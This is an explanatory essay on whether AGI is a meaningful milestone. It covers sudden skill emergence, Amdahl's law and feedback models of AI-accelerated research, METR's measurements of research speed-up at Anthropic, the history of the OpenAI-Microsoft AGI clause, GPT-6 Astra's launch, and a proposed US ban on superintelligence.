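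These experiments are good evidence that individual skills can appear suddenly, at least in small models. Baherwani and colleagues used models with at most 410 million parameters, and nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to see how much the results depend on chance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a model's output, but again in small models.

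Even if AI models acquire individual skills suddenly, they may not reach AGI suddenly. If a series of models acquires 1,000 skills, each suddenly but at different times, the total still rises gradually, as Epoch AI's index of general capability has done. AGI would have a clear boundary only if many skills depended on one thing that a model learned suddenly.

### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies gives some idea of how likely such a boundary is. The research group AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. In 2007, for example, the best chess programs made a jump of a little over five years. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports about five verified examples in all of technology and several other likely ones, though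 the group had not finished looking.

This count leaves out first appearances. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is an infinite jump by this measure. The number of AGIs will also go from zero to one someday, wherever people draw the line, so that event won't show that anything changed abruptly.

AI Impacts considered several reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that copying software costs little, so a world with no AGI could soon have millions. But any software can spread this way. A new audio player doesn't transform the world when millions of people install it, because they already had one that was slightly worse. Likewise, the first million AGIs might replace a million systems that were almost AGIs.

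Another reason is that machines' abilities are uneven. To take over a whole job, a machine must be good enough at the part that is hardest for machines, and by then it may be far better than people at the rest. Self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they arrive. AI Impacts replied that one process often replaces another without a large jump, partly because people can use the new technology for some of the work first.

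The group found none of the arguments convincing but regarded the question as open. It treated feedback separately because each improvement would be only slightly faster than the last. This would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it might seem like one to people living through it.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion and the route that Genewein and colleagues call recursive improvement both depend on this feedback. Its strength depends first on how much of the research AI can do. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, while people do the rest at the old speed. A project that used to take a year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the total speed-up is

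1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of research automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 | 2 |
| 90% | about 9 | 10 |
| 99% | about 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 99% of research work 100 times as fast as people, the 1% left to people takes up about half of the total time, and automating it would roughly double the speed. Two AI systems with almost the same abilities could therefore lead to very different rates of progress if one of them still needed a person to choose the experiments. This is a reason to treat complete automation of research as a real boundary, even if no ability appears suddenly.

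According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this law already applies at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The formula assumes that research always needs the same mixture of work, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers who can produce code with almost no effort might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR explored this possibility in a July 2026 note. Anthropic's contributors were producing about eight times as much code as before. If coding had taken half their time and the rest were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code they had a use for. So either other work is a weaker bottleneck than the formula assumes, or much of the extra code isn't very useful.

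In Kwa's own model, extra code can partly substitute for other kinds of work. For instance, if each kind contributes equally and they substitute moderately well for each other, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. He concluded that Anthropic's researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

Amdahl's law covers a single improvement in AI. Feedback begins when faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up the research again. A simple model of this is

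d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

Here *A* is the capability of AI, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is improving, *k* is a constant, and *p* represents the strength of the feedback. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year, so that progress begins at the same speed whatever *p* is. Capability then reaches these levels after the following number of years:

| Feedback | *A* = 2 | *A* = 4 | *A* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
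| *p* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| *p* = 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

When *p* is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and *A* becomes infinite after two years. In practice, the researchers would run out of chips, electricity or time for experiments at some point, and the formula would stop applying. But progress could become extremely fast before then.

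The value of *p* depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement may need more research than the last. If *p* moved from 0.9 to 1.1 because AI took over a few remaining jobs, progress would change from slowing to runaway growth without a sharp change in any ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, describes a more detailed model of this question.

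Passing the boundary might also be hard to notice. After six months, capability in the three cases above would be 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33, differences that measurement error could easily hide.

This is the best candidate for a point at which AI changes in kind, and it closely resembles the fission threshold. But it is a property of the whole research process, including the people, the chips and the supply of unsolved problems. The same model might cause runaway growth at a company with a million chips and ordinary growth at one with a thousand. The threshold therefore can't be used to sort individual systems into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

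### Measuring the feedback at Anthropic

Debates about this feedback had little direct evidence to draw on until September 2026, when Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes three measures: the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first, Anthropic used ratings from its own models and estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The meaning of "led" matters because people still supervised that work, and Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

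The 26% is not the *f* in Amdahl's law. If Claude had done 26% of the research instantly and contributed nothing else, the speed-up would have been at most 1.35 times. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower if the work that Claude leads tends to be the least important.

METR tried to measure the speed-up itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied the company's records of benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

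METR mainly compared how fast Anthropic's models improved from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have improved since. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks. The models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Changing the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. One explanation is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate their later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The comparison also relies on equal steps on the index representing equal progress.

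METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

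People's own impressions are a weaker guide. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

A dispute about Anthropic's August risk report shows how close a measurement can fall to a threshold. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No change in kind is known to occur between 1.97 and 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the company's July models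 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew much bolder conclusions from METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Adding 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same number.) That put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid progress. All the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

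Their method doesn't need a jump either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and successive doublings take the speed-up to 2, 3 and 5. They continue until the speed-up matches that of an AI that could replace the engineers. They preferred this to extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, because nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

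The result depends heavily on the trend continuing, and METR's data can't establish that it will. Two slopes can show that progress became faster, but they can't determine the value of *p*. AI tools might have raised the pace once, and it could then stay at the new level. If the feedback is strong, the pace should keep rising in later measurements. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and said it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

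### Is AGI the right milestone?

Even a real change in the pace of research might not coincide with AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability will bring sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had an unmistakable test of success, an explosion, and produced weapons that soon affected the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear test of success nor such rapid effects.

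Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI will take decades to change the economy, as electricity, computers and the Internet did, because companies must build useful products, train workers and reorganise. They also separate capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A model may be able to run a bank's trading desk, but it has no power over the bank's money until someone gives it access. In their view, no level of capability automatically puts AI beyond human control.

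They also doubt that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. AI research may need real-world data and expensive computation, and researchers may concentrate on popular ideas and neglect better ones. But they accept that they could be wrong and that recursive self-improvement could bring some discontinuities, so they want early warning of recursive self-improvement. They don't think a definition of AGI can provide that warning, because AGI might arrive long before recursive self-improvement or long after it.

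Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, agrees that AGI is a poor milestone but takes the possibility of a change in kind more seriously. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away. When all existing AI was narrow, the word pointed in a clear enough direction. Now the best systems are inside the cloud, beyond some people's definitions and far short of others'. She suggests that anyone who predicts a great change should name the development that would cause it, and she gives four examples:

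- AI research that needs no people, which could start an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses
- AI that can sustain itself, and so could survive without humans
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

These developments could happen years apart and in any order. An AI that could do all AI research might be unable to repair a power station, and Searle would add that it might have no mind.

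In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra worked out the self-sustaining case in detail in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a population of AI systems, together with chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, maintain the electricity supply and eventually invent replacements for scarce materials. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

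The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI could run every chip factory but people still ran them, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this dependence as an advantage because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate quickly once they can. Anyone who expects adoption to take decades will make a very different forecast, and the disagreement will be specifically about the speed of adoption.

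A population of AI systems without human help would either replace its losses or gradually shrink, so there is a real threshold. It would be harder to tell which side of it a population was on, because nobody can remove the people to check, and a population that was going to fail might operate for years on existing spare parts. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them.

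People disagreed about GPT-6 Astra even when they had the same test results, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that AGI would not be obvious. METR's findings are evidence against expecting AI research to continue at its old pace, though a doubling is far from unlimited acceleration. The code review delays at Anthropic are the sort of bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. AI Impacts had said it would take the feedback argument more seriously if someone found strong reason to expect a fast and persistent effect. METR has found evidence that the effect may be fast, but it cannot show with about a year of data that the effect will persist.

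This evidence does little to weaken the argument about slow adoption. Anthropic's engineers build the tools they use, work almost entirely on computers and can start using a new model on the day it is ready. None of this is true of a hospital or a chip factory, so the company's experience is weak evidence of how soon AI could change medicine or sustain itself without people.

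## Why do definitions of AGI keep changing?

People have kept revising the definition of AGI while the technology was changing. They made some revisions after learning how machines perform a task. Other revisions served the interests of the people who made them, especially once a contract tied large sums of money to what counted as AGI.

### The AI effect

For much of the twentieth century, many people treated chess as a test of intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most people decided that chess took less intelligence than they had thought.

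People tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet." Reading printed text and planning a driving route were once research problems in AI, but hardly anyone now calls a phone intelligent for doing them.

The word "intelligence" makes such revisions easy. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called it a "suitcase word" because it holds many different mental processes, as Sinha (2026) recalls in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* Someone can stop counting chess as a sign of intelligence and still point to many other abilities that the word covers and machines lack.

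Dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes right, though AI researchers have long complained that this denies them credit. Passing a test is evidence of general intelligence only if a machine without general intelligence would probably fail. Suppose someone in 1979 gave a generally intelligent machine a 90% chance of becoming chess champion and any other machine a 5% chance. A win would then be 18 times as likely from the general machine, which is strong evidence. Deep Blue's engineers showed that very fast search and hand-written rules were enough to win. If that raises the other machine's chance to 90% as well, a win is no longer evidence of general intelligence, and someone who then drops chess as a test is correcting a mistake about what chess requires.

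Rejecting each test after a machine passes it is more like evasion when the critic never explains how a machine could pass without the ability in question. No result could prove such a critic wrong. Demanding more of machines than of people is also suspicious. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, yet few would deny that they have general intelligence. Anyone who denies it to a machine only because the machine cannot form lasting memories should explain how the two cases differ.

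*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 framework for judging AGI definitions, adds some procedural conditions. People should set the threshold in advance, record any changes, apply a new rule only to later results, and keep earlier results interpretable. The ARC-AGI benchmarks meet most of these conditions. After systems beat the original version using large amounts of computation, the organisers published a harder version under a new number and explained why. But scores on the two versions cannot be compared directly, so even an open and well-explained revision interrupts the record of progress.

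### Boundary-work and boundary objects

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" in 1983 for the ways scientists distinguish their work from other activities to gain authority, money or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rival he was comparing it with. He stressed that science was useful and rested on observed facts when he compared it with religion, but stressed theory and the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

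According to Sinha, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. Norbert Wiener dominated that field at the time. The promoters of "AGI" later similarly set themselves apart from researchers who worked on single tasks.

Like Tyndall, a company may have reason to define AGI differently for different audiences. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a definition based on economic effects can support the claim that AGI is near, which helps the company raise capital, or that it is still distant, which helps the company avoid regulation.

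Vague categories can also help people cooperate. In 1989, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described how a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, had worked with amateur naturalists, trappers and university officials who wanted different things from it. They called the things these groups shared "boundary objects", which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. For example, the amateurs' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

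To a researcher, "AGI" may mean a scientific goal, to an investor a product that could do most paid work, and to a safety specialist a danger to prepare for. They can attend the same meeting or join the same company without agreeing on a meaning. But a contract that uses the term needs a single definition to settle disputes when the parties' interests conflict.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose central term, AGI, came from the charter OpenAI published in April 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because the charter was a statement of purpose, nobody had to decide how much work counted as "most", or whether to include physical work such as plumbing.

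OpenAI has also used other wordings. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". "Automated" is the broader term, since it also covers machines like dishwashers. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. When it announced the deal, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge that the contract defined AGI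 in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter.

This version was meant to reconcile OpenAI's need for money with its promise that AGI would benefit everyone. OpenAI could sell its current technology to pay for computing power while withholding AGI from an investor. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* describes the purpose as preventing Microsoft from misusing AGI. But OpenAI would decide when it had reached AGI, and it stood to gain from declaring that it had, while Microsoft risked losing technology that its products relied on.

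A reported 2023 agreement reduced that risk by tying AGI to profit. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI capped its investors' profits, so the test postponed AGI until the company could pay them in full. That was a long way off, since OpenAI was expected to lose around $5 billion in 2024, according to Heise.

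The profit test also left room for argument, although a sum of money sounds much more exact than "most economically valuable work". Heise described the test as requiring that the profit be earned, but the wording that The Information reported requires only the ability to earn it. Under that wording, someone would have to forecast the profits over an unstated period. Profit is also a poor guide to generality. A narrow program that designed several very successful drugs might pass, and an AGI that its owner gave away would earn nothing.

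By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their contract and could not agree on what AGI meant. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring that they had achieved AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

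OpenAI had doubts about the idea too, even though the contract still treated AGI as a single threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. In March the company had written that it no longer expected a sudden change at AGI, and that the first such system would be one in a gradual series of increasingly useful systems.

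Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so OpenAI could no longer be the only judge of its own claim. The new terms also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and extended its rights to cover models made after AGI, so it would lose less if AGI were declared. Neither change specified how the experts would recognise AGI, and The Decoder noted that the companies had not published the panel's criteria or members.

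The two companies issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. They wanted to make clear that these deals did not affect their own agreement. According to OpenAI (2026), the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

Two months later the companies amended the agreement again. In the April announcement, OpenAI described its payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The main differences from October 2025 are:

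| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not covered in the announcement |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with some exceptions | Through any company's cloud |
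| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the payments at 20% of revenue, the same rate as before. The new terms resolved the uncertainty by removing AGI from the calculation, so the date and the financial accounts are enough to determine when the payments should stop. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, interpreted the change the same way.

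The amendment shows that both companies would accept dates and a cap in place of a condition that depended on AGI. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, the public documents do not reveal the companies' motives, whether they found the old condition unworkable, or whether the panel still has any role. The companies also had ordinary business reasons to renegotiate. Foley notes that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google, and the analysts she quotes mention regulators' concerns and a general wish to depend less on a single partner.

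The change also doesn't prove that AGI is meaningless or far away. Two parents might agree to sell their house "when the children have grown up" and later replace that phrase with a date. This would avoid an argument about what counts as grown up without affecting whether or when the children grow up.

### Has AGI arrived?

Under the October 2025 terms, a panel of experts would have had to verify any formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI's payments would have ended if the panel agreed. By September 2026, declaring AGI no longer had those consequences. That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the end of a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra.

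Brockman's claim was less definite than his slogan. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The New Stack's account of the briefing, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

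Journalists described the company's position differently. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the start of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that the view was Brockman's own.

The claim can be tested against the charter's definition. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said Astra could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. The range is impressive, but a list of successes doesn't show what share of all valuable work Astra can do, how often it fails, or whether it does the work better than people.

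OpenAI's GDPval test is meant to measure economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that the launch materials left it out. The omission doesn't prove that Astra did badly, but a GDPval result would have been more relevant to the charter than a score on unfamiliar games. Even a perfect result would not have shown that Astra met the charter's definition of AGI, because GDPval consists of work done mainly on computers and the charter doesn't exclude physical jobs.

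Other replies concerned Brockman's reasons for using the term. Siegler argued that AGI had become a marketing term, so OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* noted that the launch came ahead of a planned stock-market listing. A financial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but not evidence that it is false. The same article allowed that Brockman might well be right.

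Later that month, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Trump argued for calling advanced AI "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. He did not claim that any system had reached a new level. Bostrom reserved the word for intellects far beyond the human level, but Trump's usage could cover a chatbot that makes simple mistakes, such as miscounting the mugs in a photograph.

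Sinha objects to this kind of language because it leads people to think of software as a mind, which misdirects public concern and regulation. A simpler problem is that voters will have trouble telling what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit if politicians use the same word for both the products now on sale and a machine smarter than any human. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose such a ban permanently on the day of Astra's launch, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

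### Should researchers give up the goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that AI research should not have AGI as its guiding aim. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and they think talk of AGI makes every one of them worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and don't notice that they want different things.
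- Supercharging bad science: a vague goal makes it unclear what an experiment tests, and researchers can interpret almost any result as progress.
- Presuming value-neutrality: a definition looks purely technical although someone has decided which abilities matter.
- Goal lottery: luck or money determines the goal. Examples include defining AGI by economic value and chasing the top score on a popular benchmark.
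- Generality debt: developers promise a system that can do anything and postpone deciding what it should do.
- Normalized exclusion: the people whom AI will affect, experts from other fields, and researchers without large computers have little say in its goals.

The trap of generality debt is directly relevant to capability categories. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including how many kinds of tasks a system can do, how many kinds of data it accepts, and how well it performs on material it wasn't trained on. A system might become more general in one sense without becoming more general in the others. They cite research that found most papers never define generality, even when their argument depends on it.

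They also say the $100 billion test departs sharply from OpenAI's public definition. They doubt that focusing on profit will lead to the most useful products, particularly for minority groups.

They recommend replacing the single aim with many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people and each pursued through several approaches. For instance, a hospital and an AI company could aim to reduce missed tumours in a particular kind of scan. Doctors could check whether fewer tumours were missed, and patients could object if the goal was the wrong one.

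The paper makes a stronger case that AGI is a poor scientific target than that the term causes the problems it describes. Researchers chase benchmark scores in narrow fields too, and small laboratories would still lack computing power if everyone stopped saying "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes these problems worse, and they don't measure by how much. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is a worthy aim but even harder to test than AGI.

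They also consider the reply that AGI merely needs a better definition. They credit Morris and colleagues with making some of the disagreements explicit, and they cannot rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they think a single grand goal conflicts with having many specific ones, and they expect the cultural associations of "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully researchers define their terms.

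### Scoring the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a different approach. It leaves the word in use and asks whether each definition could serve as a public standard, one that independent judges could apply to a system and reach a verdict. The framework rates definitions as high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. Is there a test that a system could clearly pass or fail?
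2. Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance?
3. Does it state whether the system must act on its own? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. Does it specify the standard or the group of people for comparison?
5. Will the rule mean the same thing over time?

The author groups definitions by what they measure and scores one example of each:

| What the definition measures | Example scored | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
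|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | A composite of popular claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Ability to replace paid work | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of levels | The grid by Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Match with human mental abilities | The AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
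| Efficiency at learning new skills | François Chollet's definition, tested by ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

On another view, a single shared definition of AGI is neither possible nor desirable. This view scores low on the first criterion and is not rated on the others because it has no threshold to assess.

The author doesn't add the ratings together, because a total would hide the differences between definitions. A separate audit covers who wrote a definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. For the AGI clause, the audit shows that OpenAI could at first certify AGI alone, but from October 2025 it needed a panel's agreement. The two companies could bargain over the condition, whereas a country that copies an AI company's definition into its laws has no comparable say when the company revises it.

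The author tested the framework on the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. A performance definition could support the claim if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. Under the charter's definition, the claim remained unclear without evidence that AI could replace most work. Morris and colleagues had rated the systems they examined as only Emerging, and neither of the other two definitions supported the claim.

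The evidence behind these verdicts has since changed. The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the hidden problems, while GPT-6 Astra later got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 using OpenAI's own scaffold. Chollet's approach might now give a more favourable answer, but the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would still exclude a model that could not store new memories.

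A single author chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same results. The performance category scored worst, but its example is the author's own reconstruction. A careful supporter of that approach could specify a list of tasks and a comparison group in advance, which would probably raise several of its scores.

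The ratings also apply to only one use of a definition, so a definition that scores low could still be useful for other purposes. The author accepts that people who want to coordinate their work can tolerate more vagueness than a judge can, and that a safety rule may reasonably allow false alarms in exchange for early action.

### What a loose term was good for

The term "AGI" helped create a research community because its meaning was loose. In the early 2000s, people who wanted to build broadly capable machines disagreed about whether to use logic, neural networks or designs modelled on the brain. The new name let them publish and meet together without first agreeing on a definition. DeepMind and OpenAI later used the goal of building AGI to attract researchers and investors.

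It is hard to tell how much the name contributed to later progress. The transformer came from research on translation, and its inventors didn't need a theory of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that one dominant goal can draw money and computing power away from other good ideas. But they accept that a strong shared goal may be crucial in some circumstances, such as organising a response to climate change.

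The Berkeley museum also combined flexibility with fixed requirements. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, expected collectors to preserve animals in a set way and to record where and when they had caught them. Trappers could ignore Grinnell's theories about evolution, but the museum had little use for an animal without a place and a date. OpenAI did something similar in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) named AGI in the company's mission without defining it, and the next day the company announced a contract with a date and a cap.

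## Can a law ban superintelligence without banning present AI?

OpenAI and Microsoft ended their dispute over AGI by using dates and a payment cap instead of a definition. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence cannot avoid defining it so easily, and they have to write the definition before superintelligence exists. A law that covers only machines far beyond human ability may not apply to anything until someone has built one, but a law that applies earlier may forbid systems that people already use.

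The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. According to Axios, Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill, which has not become law, has three main restrictions:

- a permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence
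- a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI, identified by training compute, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place

Only the pause is temporary. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### What counts as superintelligence?

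*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before introducing the bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The introduced bill seems narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), its definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

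Campaigners had already proposed a stricter definition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which it described as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

| Definition | Performance required | Compared with | Range of abilities |
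|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's early version | Much smarter | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| Bostrom's later version | Greatly superior | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Future of Life Institute | Significantly better | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar | Equal or better | Humans | A broad range |
| Introduced bill, according to Stan | Better | Humans | Most domains or tasks |

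The word "match" in the sponsors' summary makes the largest difference. It means the summary includes a machine that equals people at every mental task, which many researchers call AGI and both of Bostrom's versions exclude. "A broad range" lowers the standard further, since a range can be broad without including most tasks. Genewein and colleagues require even an AGI to perform about as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks. A model that matched people in mathematics, programming, law and translation but failed at most other things might be a superintelligence under the summary without being an AGI under their definition.

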